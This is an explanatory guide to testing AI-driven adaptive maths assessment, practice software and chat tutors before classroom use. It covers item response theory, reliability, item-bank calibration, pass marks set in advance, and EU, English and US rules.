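# Testing AI-driven adaptive assessment and tutoring before use with students

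## How adaptive tests and AI tutors work

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the student's answers so far. A student who answers correctly usually gets a harder question and one who answers wrongly gets an easier one, so two classmates may see few of the same questions. In an appendix to a 2022 textbook on test theory, de Ayala traces the idea to the Binet–Simon intelligence test of the early 1900s, in which a trained examiner picked the next group of questions according to how the person was doing. Software now chooses the questions. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing*, name the SAT, the GRE and the GMAT among the exams that use the method. Chalkbeat's *Fewer than half of NJ third graders meet reading standards* (2026) reported that New Jersey's latest state tests changed from a fixed set of questions to an adaptive format.

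AI tutors, which are much newer than adaptive tests, use a language model to talk with students about schoolwork. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to write more text. Schools also buy practice software, which sets exercises and tracks the skills a student has learned. One product can combine all three, and each makes a different kind of decision about a student.

In a hypothetical maths package for 11- to 14-year-olds, every student starts the term with an adaptive test of 20 items (single questions or tasks), which the software picks from a stored collection called the item bank. The result determines where the student starts in skill practice. The software then sets exercises on topics such as adding fractions or solving linear equations until it estimates that the student has learned them. Students who get stuck can type questions to a chat tutor beside the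 exercises.

### The adaptive loop

The adaptive test keeps a running estimate of the student's ability in maths. Psychometricians, the statisticians who specialise in testing, write this estimate as θ (theta) and put it on a scale where the student population has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If abilities follow a bell curve, a student at θ = 1 is ahead of about 84% of the population and a student at θ = −1 is ahead of about 16%. According to *Application and Simulation of Computerized Adaptive Tests Through the Package catsim* (Meneghetti and Aquino Junior, 2017), the test makes a first estimate, selects an item, re-estimates ability from all the answers so far, and then either stops or selects another item.

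The first estimate is a guess, because the student has not answered anything yet. A common choice is θ = 0, the population average, though a school could use last year's result instead. The test uses this guess to choose the first item, but de Ayala cites work by Frederic Lord, a founder of modern test theory, showing that in a test of about 25 items the choice of first item has almost no effect on the precision of the final estimate.

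Next the software chooses an item, usually the one that would most reduce uncertainty about the student's ability, given the current estimate. In practice, this is an item the student has roughly an even chance of getting right. As a result, nearly everyone gets about half the questions wrong, which can alarm parents. The number of correct answers therefore means little by itself, since eleven right out of twenty hard items is a much better performance than eleven right out of twenty easy ones.

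Then the software scores the answer. For a multiple-choice item it only has to match a letter. Typed answers are harder to score, because 0.5, 1/2 and 2/4 may all count as correct.

After scoring each answer, the software updates its estimate of the student's ability, θ, using every answer so far. One method, maximum likelihood, finds the value of θ that makes the student's run of right and wrong answers most probable. It gives no finite estimate while the answers are all right or all wrong, because a more extreme θ always fits such a run better. Designers can move the estimate by a fixed step after each answer until the student has at least one right and one wrong answer, or they can use a Bayesian method, which starts from the spread of ability in the population and gives an estimate after a single answer.

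De Ayala prints a record of one simulated test. The student's ability estimate starts at 0, and the software adds 0.3 after each of the first four answers, all correct, to reach 1.2. The fifth answer is wrong, so the software can now use maximum likelihood, which needs both right and wrong answers. The new estimate is 1.35, higher than before the mistake, because the 1.2 was only a placeholder. The estimate then varies between 0.92 and 1.42. The test ends after 24 items with an estimate of 1.10, when no item left in the bank meets the designer's minimum for usefulness.

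Other variable-length tests stop once the standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate, falls below a target, with a cap on the number of items in case the target can't be reached. The maths package uses the simplest rule and gives every student 20 items, so some estimates are more precise than others. The estimates are least precise for very strong or very weak students if the bank holds few items that suit them.

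### Difficulty, discrimination and guessing

Students who answer different questions can share a scale only if the software has figures for how the questions compare. Item response theory (IRT) supplies them. It is a family of models that give the probability of a correct answer from the student's ability and a few properties of the item. Baker's *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (2001) gives the two-parameter model as

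P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the probability of a correct answer, e is the constant 2.718, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination.

An item's difficulty, b, is the point on the ability scale, θ, at which a student has an even chance of answering correctly. Suppose the item "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" has a = 1.2 and b = 0. An average student, at θ = 0, has a 0.50 probability of solving it, a student at θ = 1 has a probability of 0.77, and a student at θ = −1 has a probability of 0.23. If b were 1, the student at θ = 1 would have an even chance.

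Discrimination is how sharply the probability changes around that point. With a = 0.5 instead of 1.2, the weaker, average and stronger students would have probabilities of 0.38, 0.50 and 0.62, so a correct answer would be weak evidence of which student gave it. With a = 2.5, the probabilities would be 0.08, 0.50 and 0.92.

The two-parameter model implies that a very weak student almost never succeeds. On a multiple-choice item that is false, so the three-parameter model adds a floor, c, for guessing:

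P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With four equally tempting options, c is about 0.25. On the item with a = 1.2 and b = 0, the student at θ = −1 now has a 0.42 probability of answering correctly, and the average student has a 0.63 probability. Baker points out that the difficulty b is now the ability at which this probability is halfway between c and 1, so it marks the 50% point only when there is no guessing. Baker also treats values of c above 0.35 as unacceptable.

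An item's format usually determines which model to use. *S2A3* (Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues, 2026) describes an English test from the language-learning company Duolingo that uses both models. When test-takers decide whether a word is real or made up, the test uses the three-parameter model with c fixed at 0.25. When they supply a missing word, the two-parameter model is enough because a lucky guess is unlikely. By the same logic, the maths package would use the three-parameter model for multiple-choice items and the two-parameter model for typed answers.

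Discrimination figures from two vendors are directly comparable only if both vendors use the same version of the formula. Some psychometricians multiply a by about 1.7 inside the exponent, originally to match an earlier model based on the bell curve. An item with a = 1.2 without this multiplier has a of about 0.7 with it. The formulas above leave the multiplier out.

### Information, standard error and reliability

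An answer is most useful when nobody could have predicted it. Item information measures this: it is how much an answer to an item narrows the uncertainty about a student of a given ability. In the two-parameter model

item information = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when the student has an even chance of answering correctly, and shrinks towards zero as success or failure becomes nearly certain. For an item with a = 1.2 and difficulty equal to the student's ability, information is 1.44 × 0.25 = 0.36. It drops to 0.26 if the student's ability is one standard deviation away from the item's difficulty, and to 0.11 at two. Guessing also reduces information. With c = 0.25, the item matched to the student's ability yields only 0.22. Because a is squared in the formula, doubling an item's discrimination quadruples its peak information. A rule that always selects the most informative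 item will therefore select the same few repeatedly, which is why designers set exposure limits.

Information adds up across the items a student answers, and the standard error follows from the total:

standard error = 1 / √(total information)

Twenty items perfectly matched to a student's ability, each with a discrimination of a = 1.2 and no guessing, give total information of 7.2 and a standard error of 0.37. If the student could take many such tests without learning or tiring, about two thirds of the estimates would fall within 0.37 of the student's true ability. For an exactly average student, that range runs from roughly the 35th to the 65th percentile.

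The same arithmetic shows why adaptive tests are useful. A fixed test of twenty such items, all at difficulty 0, would measure an average student as well as an adaptive test would. But each item would provide only 0.11 of information about a student at θ = 2, and the standard error would be 0.67. de Ayala points out that, in general, an adaptive test cannot beat a good fixed test in the middle of the scale. Adaptive tests are meant to measure students elsewhere on the scale just as precisely.

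Reliability measures precision as the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between students, from 0 to 1. On a scale where ability has standard deviation 1, reliability at a given ability is 1 − SE², where SE is the standard error. The maths package, at its best, reaches 1 − 0.14 = 0.86. A clinical screening test in *Computerized Adaptive Testing for Schizotypal Personality Disorder* used standard errors of 0.447, 0.386 and 0.316 as stopping points, which correspond to reliabilities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. Reaching those levels would take 14, 19 and 28 items if each item gave 0.36 units of information. A 20-item test therefore cannot reach 0.90 unless its items discriminate better than a = 1.2.

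Other definitions of reliability give different figures. Lee (2026), in *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?*, shows that when a test is equally informative at every ability, the main definitions for ability estimates agree, with a common value on this scale of I/(I + 1), where I is total information. For the maths package that is 0.88, compared with 0.86 from 1 − SE². The 0.88 is higher because it compares the error with the variance of the estimates, which includes error, while 1 − SE² uses the variance of true ability alone. The gap widens as tests get less informative. At I = 2 the two figures are 0.67 and 0.50, and below I = 1 the 1 − SE² figure is negative, as Meneghetti and Aquino Junior warn. Across 889 sets of real test and questionnaire answers, Lee found that 30% had reliability below 0.80 under a lenient definition and 52% did under a strict one.

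### Formulas and learned rules for choosing items

The rule "take the item with the most information" is a formula, so a reviewer who has the item parameters and the current θ can recompute the choice in a spreadsheet. A machine-learned selection rule replaces the formula with a model trained on the stored answers of many past students. In one common design, the training software picks some of the questions each student answered, estimates ability from those answers, and then predicts the student's answers to questions it held back. More accurate predictions produce a higher reward, and training adjusts the rule to increase that reward. Such a rule can pick up patterns that the formula ignores, and it can work with measurement models other than IRT. But training costs money, the rule can absorb biases in the old data, and a reviewer usually cannot tell why it chose a particular item. Zhuang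 and colleagues are machine-learning researchers who rate the new methods highly, but they report that these have not replaced statistical rules in practice, particularly where speed or a clear explanation matters.

Some designs add chance to the information formula. The Duolingo system that Sharpnack and colleagues describe draws each item's a and b at random from their plausible values, then picks an item at random, with informative items more likely to be chosen. New items can therefore join the live test without a separate pilot. In 100,000 simulated sessions, the ability estimates were as accurate as those from a version that used single best values for a and b. Two students with identical answers may see different items, so reconstructing a student's test requires the log.

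### Practice software and AI tutors

An adaptive test assumes that the student's ability stays constant during the test. Practice software has to expect ability to change, since each exercise is meant to make the student better at the next one. It also needs more detail than one overall estimate, so it divides the subject into skills and uses successive answers to estimate which ones the student has learned, a method called knowledge tracing. A correct answer raises the estimate for that skill and a wrong answer lowers it, with an allowance for slips and lucky guesses. When the estimate passes a set threshold, the software makes a mastery decision and moves the student on. Some adaptive tests also estimate individual skills, using a model that Zhuang and colleagues describe. For example, 3/4 + 1/6 requires a student to find a common denominator and then add the fractions. In that model, a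 student who has both skills answers correctly except for an occasional slip, and a student who lacks either one answers correctly only by guessing.

The chat tutor works differently from both. Its language model receives text, such as the developer's instructions, the exercise on the screen and the conversation so far, and writes a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Nobody can calibrate the replies in advance, as test developers do with items, because the number of possible replies is unlimited and the same question can get different replies on different days. The replies also have no equivalent of a standard error. A wrong explanation can read as smoothly as a right one, and an 11-year-old who needed to ask is poorly equipped to notice the error.

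### Errors that can hurt a student

The first danger in the adaptive test is a wrong score. The standard error describes the unavoidable error in a score, but it does not account for faulty marking. Computer marking is already in dispute elsewhere. In Texas, requests to rescore state tests nearly tripled in a year as more schools sought reviews of written answers graded by computer, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), though the rise does not show how many scores were wrong. In the maths package, one correct answer marked wrong lowers the final θ by roughly a divided by total information, or 1.2/7.2 = 0.17. If the software rejects every unsimplified fraction, three such items lower the student's θ by about 0.5, which is more than the standard error.

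An inaccurate score can put a student in the wrong course. Suppose the package sends everyone with an estimate below 0 to an easier course. A student whose true ability is 0.2 belongs in the harder course. But if the standard error is 0.37, that student has about a 3 in 10 chance of being placed in the easier one, even if the marking is perfect.

Practice software can waste a student's time by deciding too late or too early that the student has mastered a skill. If it decides too late, the student keeps practicing a skill they already have. If it decides too early, the student might, for example, move on to linear equations without being able to handle the fractions in them. Teachers may find the early decision harder to spot, since a student who moves on quickly appears to be doing well.

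The tutor's typical error is bad advice. It might accept 4/10 as the answer to 3/4 + 1/6 (the correct answer is 11/12), confirming the student's mistaken belief that you add fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms. It might also give the correct answer too readily. A student who copies 11/12 into the exercise box gets the mark, and the practice software counts it as evidence that the student can add fractions.

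## Deciding what the system must be shown to do

Before testing starts, the developer or the school has to write down what each output is for, which decision it feeds, whom a wrong output would harm, what evidence would show that it is good enough, and which result counts as a pass. Testing a maths package for "accuracy" in general is not useful, because putting a student in the wrong group, deciding too early that they have mastered a topic, and explaining fractions badly do different amounts of harm.

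The pass mark has to be set before the team sees its results, because afterwards the team can usually find a measure on which the product does well. The maths package has a reliability of 0.86 by one formula and 0.88 by another. If the school asks for 0.87 without naming the formula, the vendor can pick the one that passes.

### Validity

Psychometricians try not to call a test "validated" without saying what its scores will be used for, though vendors often do. Their main reference work, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish together, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. The same score can therefore be valid for one use and not for another. The package's test score may be good evidence of where a student should start practising but weak evidence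 of which course the student should take. It is no evidence of how well this year's teacher teaches, because students sit the test at the start of term.

The *Standards* describe five sources of evidence, and each raises a question about the maths package. Do the items cover what 11- to 14-year-olds study? Do students solve them the way the designers expect? For example, a student can answer a multiple-choice version of "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" by trying each option, which shows arithmetic but not algebra. Do the answers fit the assumption of a single maths ability? Do the scores agree with scores on other maths tests? What happens to students after the school acts on the scores?

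Schools tend to skip the last question, which is whether students placed in an easier course learn more there than they would have in the harder one. Unless they do, even a perfectly accurate score doesn't justify the placement. The answer depends on the school's own courses and teachers, so a vendor's studies of score accuracy can't provide it.

### A table of claims

Even if the standard error is 0.37 for every student, a school that splits a year group into two maths courses at θ = 0 will put about 11% of students in the wrong course, or about 23 in a year group of 200. A school that will accept at most 5% can use this calculation to reject the design before anyone tests it, and ask for a longer test or a different way of placing students.

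One alternative is to send every student with an estimate between −0.5 and 0.5 to a teacher, who also looks at classwork. Teachers would then review just over a third of the students. The software would place the rest, and its mistakes would affect about 1% of the year group.

Choosing the next exercise needs much less precision. A poor choice wastes a couple of the student's minutes, and the student's answer helps the software correct itself. The table lists both uses and the package's other decisions. The pass marks are examples for this invented product, not industry norms.

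| Output and use | Harm if it is wrong | Evidence needed first | Example pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score sets the maths group | A year in the wrong course | Simulated tests, agreement with a longer test, later progress of students near the line | Software alone misplaces at most 2% of students |
| Test score sets the starting skill | Some days of practice that is too easy or too hard | Simulated tests, answers from the first week | 80% of students get between half and nine tenths of their first 20 exercises right |
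| Practice record picks the next exercise | A few minutes lost | Predictions compared with past students' answers | Predictions beat the average success rate for the skill |
| Practice record triggers a mastery decision | A gap beneath later topics | A delayed check with new questions | 85% of students still get four out of five right two weeks later |
| Chat tutor explains a step | A mistaken belief, or an answer to copy | Maths teachers mark a sample of conversations | No maths error in 300 replies |

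The loose pass mark for choosing exercises assumes that errors go in both directions. If the software marks every unsimplified fraction wrong, a student may spend weeks on exercises that are too easy, although each one wastes only minutes. The test for that row should therefore also check whether some students always get work that is too easy.

People also find new uses for a system's records and scores. A teacher who can see the practice records may start counting them towards a term grade, and a parent may read the test score as a measure of intelligence. Under the *Standards*, publishers should warn people about likely uses that nobody has evaluated, so the claims table also needs to list excluded uses. For the maths package, these would include term grades, teacher appraisal and the diagnosis of learning difficulties.

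### Education in the EU AI Act

The difference between setting a maths group and picking an exercise also matters in European law. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It permits systems in its "high-risk" class but imposes duties on the companies that provide them and the organisations that use them. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that put a system in this class. Four of them concern education, and they cover AI systems whose purpose is to

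- determine access or admission to educational and vocational training institutions at all levels, or assign people to them;
- evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process";
- assess the appropriate level of education that a person will receive or be able to access;
- monitor students and detect prohibited behaviour during tests.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives examples for each entry. Adaptive placement tools that recommend beginner, intermediate or advanced classes are high-risk. So are systems that grade work counting towards a final mark, classify students for special education or watch for cheating in exams. Adaptive learning systems that adjust the difficulty of material are not high-risk, nor are tutoring systems that give feedback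 or language apps that students choose to use by themselves. For learning outcomes, the Commission relies on the distinction between summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification or closes a formal unit of study, and formative evaluation, which helps a student improve along the way.

On this reading, the adaptive test is high-risk if its score sets maths groups, while skill practice and the chat tutor are not. The practice software would also be high-risk if its records fed into grades. The Commission gives the example of a learning assistant that writes a report at the end of each unit. The assistant is high-risk because teachers use the reports to decide grades, even though the reports also help students improve. Modules that together influence a decision about a person count as one system, so a vendor can't avoid the high-risk classification by selling the practice software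 separately if its records help to set the groups.

A teacher's approval does not take a placement test out of the high-risk class either. A vendor can claim an exemption for a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for a human assessment. For example, a calculator that averages a student's marks qualifies. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling broadly means using people's personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, and the European Commission expects the listed education systems to do this often.

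The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are most open to challenge on learning outcomes. The Act's entry includes outcomes that steer learning, and choosing exercises from a student's answers seems to fit that description. The Commission nevertheless limits the entry to evaluations that lead towards a final decision about a student's path. A court could disagree, since the general part of the draft states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

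A vendor might also argue that a test running on a fixed information formula isn't AI, since the Act's definition refers to systems that infer how to generate their outputs. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) wants a broad definition because less complex systems can also be biased.

By early December 2026 the Commission had not published final guidelines. According to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year.

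The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties will apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A placement test that a state school buys now could therefore run unchanged for more than three years before the duties apply.

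The Act comes close to requiring a claims table. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand to suit the system's purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Neither article gives a figure, so one vendor could allow 2% of students to be placed in the wrong group and another 15%. Technical standards may eventually narrow the choice, but the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest are in development.

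From 2 December 2027, Article 27 also requires schools that are public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for that assessment until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, these schools will have to use it and send the assessment results to the national authority that supervises AI products.

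### England's product safety standards

England has no equivalent of the high-risk class. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), updated on 19 January, sets out safety standards for generative AI products in schools and colleges. They apply to the chat tutor but not to an adaptive test that picks from stored items, unless a language model writes the items or marks the answers.

Suppliers should state the product's purpose, its subject, the age of its learners and its use cases, which they select from a list of eight. The maths package would fall under personalised learning, assessment and digital assistants. Suppliers should also provide "sufficient evidence" that the product does what they say.

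Some of the standards are precise enough to check in an afternoon. The tutor should start with hints or partial steps, ask the student for input, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. A reviewer can type "What is 3/4 + 1/6?" without attempting an answer and see whether the tutor replies 11/12. The product should also report how often students ask it to do their thinking for them, and enforce time limits that students can't bypass.

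Other standards don't set a clear threshold for passing. The Department for Education asks for "sufficient testing" with a diverse and realistic range of users, and for products that consistently perform as intended, but it doesn't specify how many conversations to test or how many explanations may be wrong. If a tutor gives away the full solution in one conversation out of fifty, a supplier and a school could reasonably disagree about whether it meets the standard. The department is now working with the University of Oxford on an online resource of practical examples, according to the university's *Call for Submissions*.

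Officials' descriptions of the standards also leave their legal force unclear. Olivia Bailey, an education minister, told Parliament on 27 January that they set out safeguards developers "must meet", according to Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026). But the document is guidance, and most of its expectations begin with "should" or "we expect". Some rest on binding law, such as data protection and equality legislation, but the rule about giving hints before solutions does not.

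Vendors that sell in both England and the EU face different rules on detecting students' emotions. England expects AI tutors to detect signs of distress in what students write and to alert the school's safeguarding lead. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission has interpreted the ban as covering inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so an alert based on typed text is probably lawful in the EU, but using a webcam to spot bored students would be illegal.

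### Professional standards and US law

The current edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published in 2014, predates AI tutors built on language models. In June 2024, its three sponsoring bodies appointed a committee to revise it (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024), but the committee has not yet produced a new edition.

The *Standards* set no minimum reliability. They call for more precision as the consequences of a decision grow, and they advise against using a single test score to make a decision that has a major effect on a student. For the maths package, this supports having a teacher review students near the dividing line. The *Standards* are professional guidance and bind a vendor only where a law or contract refers to them.

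US federal law does so for some tests. The Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal schools law, requires states to use their annual tests only for purposes for which they are valid and reliable, in line with recognised professional standards. The federal education department reviews the evidence, and in its 2018 guide it asks for "adequately precise" estimates from adaptive tests but gives no figure. The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act sets similar limits on the tests schools use to evaluate a child for special education, and it forbids relying on any single measure. Neither rule covers an ordinary placement test that a school buys for its maths courses. But civil rights law forbids schools that receive federal money from discriminating by race or disability, which matters if placements differ between groups.

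The Every Student Succeeds Act also grades the evidence that a programme improves results, and schools can spend certain improvement funds only on programmes with one of the top three grades. The top grade, "strong", requires at least one well-designed experiment with a statistically significant benefit. This is the closest any of these rules comes to a numerical test, but a trial with enough students can find a statistically significant benefit too small to matter. The grades also apply to whole programmes, so a package could earn the top grade even if its placement test misplaces students.

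State requirements vary, and many that apply to school software concern data. California's 2014 student privacy law, for example, bars companies from selling students' information or using it for targeted advertising. A product can comply with that law and still give wrong scores.

### For and against fixed pass marks

Regulators could fill these gaps with numbers, such as a minimum reliability for placement tests or a maximum error rate for tutors. This would help schools, because few employ a psychometrician and a head teacher learns nothing from a promise of "appropriate" accuracy. A common figure would let schools compare products. It would also stop a vendor from choosing a pass mark just below the result it expects. The AI Act's rule that thresholds be defined beforehand doesn't clearly prevent that practice.

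The case against a national minimum is that the same figure can mean different things in different schools. Reliability depends on how much the students differ from one another. The package's reliability of 0.86 falls to 0.45 in a selective school where ability has a standard deviation of 0.5, although the test measures each student just as precisely. The same test could pass or fail a minimum of 0.80 depending on where the vendor tried it out. A limit on misplaced students describes the harm better, but the results would also vary by school, because fewer students are near a dividing line at θ = 1 than near one at θ = 0.

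Numerical scores can also lead people to offset one harm against another. One method for assessing AI's effects on fundamental rights avoids this by rating likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). Mantelero (2026, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*) prepared the method as advice for EU-funded researchers, and it is not official EU guidance. The same principle suits the claims table, because a tutor that never makes a maths error doesn't compensate for a test that puts students in the wrong course.

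Even a pass mark of zero errors needs a sample size. A system that makes no mistakes in 50 replies could still have a true error rate of almost 6%, and one that makes none in 300 could have a rate of about 1%.

There are strong objections to a single national error limit for placement tests, because the harm from a wrong placement depends on the school's courses and on how easily a student can change group later. It would be better to require vendors to publish the error rate at every possible cutoff score and let each school set its own limit before it sees the results. The objections are weaker for tutors, because telling a student to add fractions by adding the tops and bottoms does much the same harm in every school. A government could therefore set a maximum error rate for tutors, provided that it also specified the questions and the number of replies to check.

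### Putting the claims in a contract

Until governments set such figures, a school can make a pass mark binding through the purchase contract. The school can attach the claims table and require the vendor to report the result for each row, including the failures. It can also ask for the item parameters and logs needed to reconstruct a student's test. It can ask for notice before the vendor changes the item bank or the language model, so that someone can retest the system. In England, schools can ask for the product's risk assessment and complaints procedure, since the Department for Education expects suppliers to have both.

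In the EU, the list of excluded uses matters to the school as much as to the vendor. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider states. But under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If a school buys the maths package for practice and then uses the mastery records to sort students into groups, the school could become responsible for the testing and documentation that the Act normally requires of the vendor.

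## Building and calibrating the item bank

The formulas in an adaptive test treat each item's difficulty, discrimination and guessing values as known. Developers have to estimate these values, normally from students' answers, in a process called calibration. Calibration errors carry through to every score, and later checks that rely on the same estimates can easily miss them.

Suppose the maths package needs a bank of 300 items. The developer writes and reviews them, tries them on students, fits an IRT model to the answers, checks that the model describes the answers well, and drops the items that fail.

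### Writing and reviewing items

The developer first decides how many items the bank needs for each topic at each level of difficulty. Without such a plan, writers tend to produce many items of medium difficulty on the topics that are easiest to write about, and the test then has few items suited to a high-ability student (θ = 2).

Language models can draft items in bulk, which moves much of the work from writing to reviewing. A maths item may have a wrong answer key, two defensible answers, or wrong options that no student would choose. For 3/4 + 1/6, the wrong options should include 4/10, because students who add the numerators and the denominators will get that answer. Software can recompute the key for most numerical items, but a person still has to spot ambiguous questions.

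Established school tests go through several reviews. NWEA's *MAP Growth Technical Report 2025* (2025), which covers an adaptive test sold to American schools, lists reviews for accuracy, bias, accessibility, copyright and style. NWEA (2023) adds, in a description of its process on the state of Maine's website, that outside reviewers check how each item matches the curriculum standard it is meant to test. This check matters for the maths package because an item labelled "linear equations" might also require negative numbers, which some 11-year-olds have not yet studied.

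Reviewers can't tell how students will respond to a question. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) describes a trial of an exam written by a language model in which every student gave the same answer to five of the questions. Those five didn't show which students knew more, so the researchers dropped them and calibrated the other 17.

### Trying items on students

No student can sit 300 items, so the developer splits them into shorter versions that share some items, known as anchor items. If one group does better than another on its version, the anchors show whether the students were stronger or the items were easier. Schroeders and Gnambs (2024), in *Example 1*, plan a small trial of this kind, with two 18-item versions that share six items.

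Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, report that the usual advice is 500 students for the two-parameter model and 1,000 for the three-parameter model. At 500 answers per item, the package's 300 items need 150,000 answers, or 5,000 students answering 30 items each. In simulations by Weber and colleagues, test versions linked best when the anchor items discriminated sharply and could not be answered correctly by guessing. The package should therefore use typed-answer items as anchors where possible.

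In *Estimability before accuracy*, Özdemir (2026) simulated a 20-item test with far fewer students. Discriminations ranged from 1 to 2 and difficulties from −2 to 2, and he fitted the two-parameter model to the answers. The table gives his results when no answers were missing, with errors calculated only from the runs in which the software produced a usable result.

| Students | Runs with a usable result | Typical error in discrimination (a) | Typical error in difficulty (b) |
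|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 42–46% | 1.29 | 0.64 |
| 60 | 66–83% | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 95–99% | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 99–100% | 0.36 | 0.22 |

A single class is therefore too small to calibrate items. Even with 200 students, the error in estimated discrimination is about a quarter of the average discrimination. Sample size had little effect on the students' ability estimates, though, which correlated with true ability at 0.91 with 40 students and 0.92 with 200. In a fixed test, every student answers every item, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. They cancel out much less in an adaptive test.

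The developer can run a simulation like Özdemir's before recruiting schools. *Sample-Size Planning in Item-Response Theory* is a tutorial on this method, in which the developer generates answers from invented students and items, fits the model, and increases the sample until the errors are small enough. More students won't correct a faulty estimation method, though. In *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026), which adds response times to the two-parameter model, the software underestimated discrimination for the items where it was highest, and doubling the sample did not reduce the error.

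The trial students should also resemble the students who will use the product. NWEA's *MAP Growth Item Calibration with Focused Samples* (2021) compared item difficulties estimated from students in the target grade with those estimated from all grades, and found that the estimates agreed for most items but not for a few. A trial that recruits only keen volunteers would make every item in the maths package look too easy.

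### Checking the fit and dropping items

Some faults in items show up before anyone fits a model. An item that nearly all students get right, or nearly all get wrong, provides little information. If students who do well on the rest of the test do badly on one item, its answer key is probably wrong. Multitudes' *Psychometric Approach* describes a children's test whose developers remove any item whose correlation with the total score is below 0.20. They also check which wrong options students choose and whether an item disadvantages one group of students.

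After fitting the model, the developer compares its predictions with the answers. For the item "Solve 3x + 5 = 20", the model predicts success rates of 23%, 50% and 77% at θ = −1, 0 and 1. If the trial shows 45%, 50% and 55%, the item discriminates much less than the model implies. One common summary, called outfit, averages the following quantity over students:

(answer − P)² / (P(1 − P))

where the answer is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The average should be close to 1. Much larger values mean that students often gave answers the model considered unlikely, such as strong students failing an easy item. Small trials make this check weak, because chance alone can push the average well away from 1.

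NWEA's developers add a new item to the regular test only if it meets set criteria for difficulty, discrimination, fit and the performance of its wrong options. They revise and retest some of the items that fail. After each round of removals, the developer of the maths package should check the remaining items against the plan. Hard topics tend to produce odd answer patterns, so removing items on statistics alone could leave the bank with hardly any on ratio.

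### How adaptive selection magnifies errors

An adaptive test selects items with high estimated discrimination more often. Some of these items do discriminate well, but calibration overestimated the discrimination of others. Because the selection rule relies on these estimates, it picks too many of the overestimated items.

Suppose 100 items suit an average student equally well, each with a true discrimination of 1.0 and no guessing. Calibration estimates each discrimination with an error of about 0.3 in either direction, which is slightly better than Özdemir's result with 200 students. The 20 highest estimates will average about 1.4. If the test gives the student those 20 items, it calculates total information of 20 × 1.4² × 0.25 = 9.8 and reports a standard error of 0.32. The real information is 20 × 1.0² × 0.25 = 5, and the real standard error is 0.45. If the 20 items were chosen at random,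 the errors would roughly cancel.

Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, measured how much calibration error leads adaptive tests to overstate their information, using simulations based on a real English grammar test that uses the three-parameter model. They calibrated banks of 197 and 788 items on 500 or 1,000 simulated students, then ran 20-item adaptive tests. With 500 students, the tests overstated their information by about 30% for abilities between −1 and 2, and by nearly 40% at worst. With 1,000 students, they overstated it by 12% to 24%. The larger bank increased the overstatement because it gave the selection rule more overestimated items to choose from. At some middle ability levels, over 90% of the items that students saw had overestimated discrimination. Tests that chose items at random barely showed the problem.

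These results are milder than the example of 1.0 and 1.4, in which reported information nearly doubles, but they still matter for the maths package. If its information is overstated by 30%, the reported standard error of 0.37 is really 0.42 and the reliability of 0.86 is really 0.82. A test that stops at a target standard error would therefore stop too soon. Under the plan in which teachers review everyone between −0.5 and 0.5, the software's own placement mistakes rise from about 1% of students to about 2%, which uses up the whole allowance in the claims table.

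Errors in the item figures affect students' scores less than their reported precision. Olea and colleagues found no difference in actual error for students with abilities between −0.5 and 1.5, whether items were calibrated on 500 or 1,000 students. In *Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Veldkamp and Verschoor, 2019), the actual error of a 20-item test was 6% to 17% higher with imperfect item figures than with the true ones.

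Developers can reduce the overstatement, but usually with some drawback. Choosing items by difficulty alone nearly removes it, because discrimination no longer affects the choice, but Olea and colleagues found that this made the ability estimates noticeably worse. Starting with nearly random choices and giving information more weight as the test goes on reduced the overstatement without that loss. Veldkamp and Verschoor tried five remedies, such as lowering the information values of the most attractive items, and none produced smaller actual errors than the ordinary adaptive test, though they mostly make the reported precision more realistic.

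A reviewer can check for the problem by having the developer split the trial students into two halves and calibrate the bank separately on each. The reviewer then runs simulated tests that choose items using the estimates from one half, and adds up the information using those from the other. An item that looked good by luck in the first half will usually look ordinary in the second. If information drops by a quarter, the vendor's reliability figure is too high.

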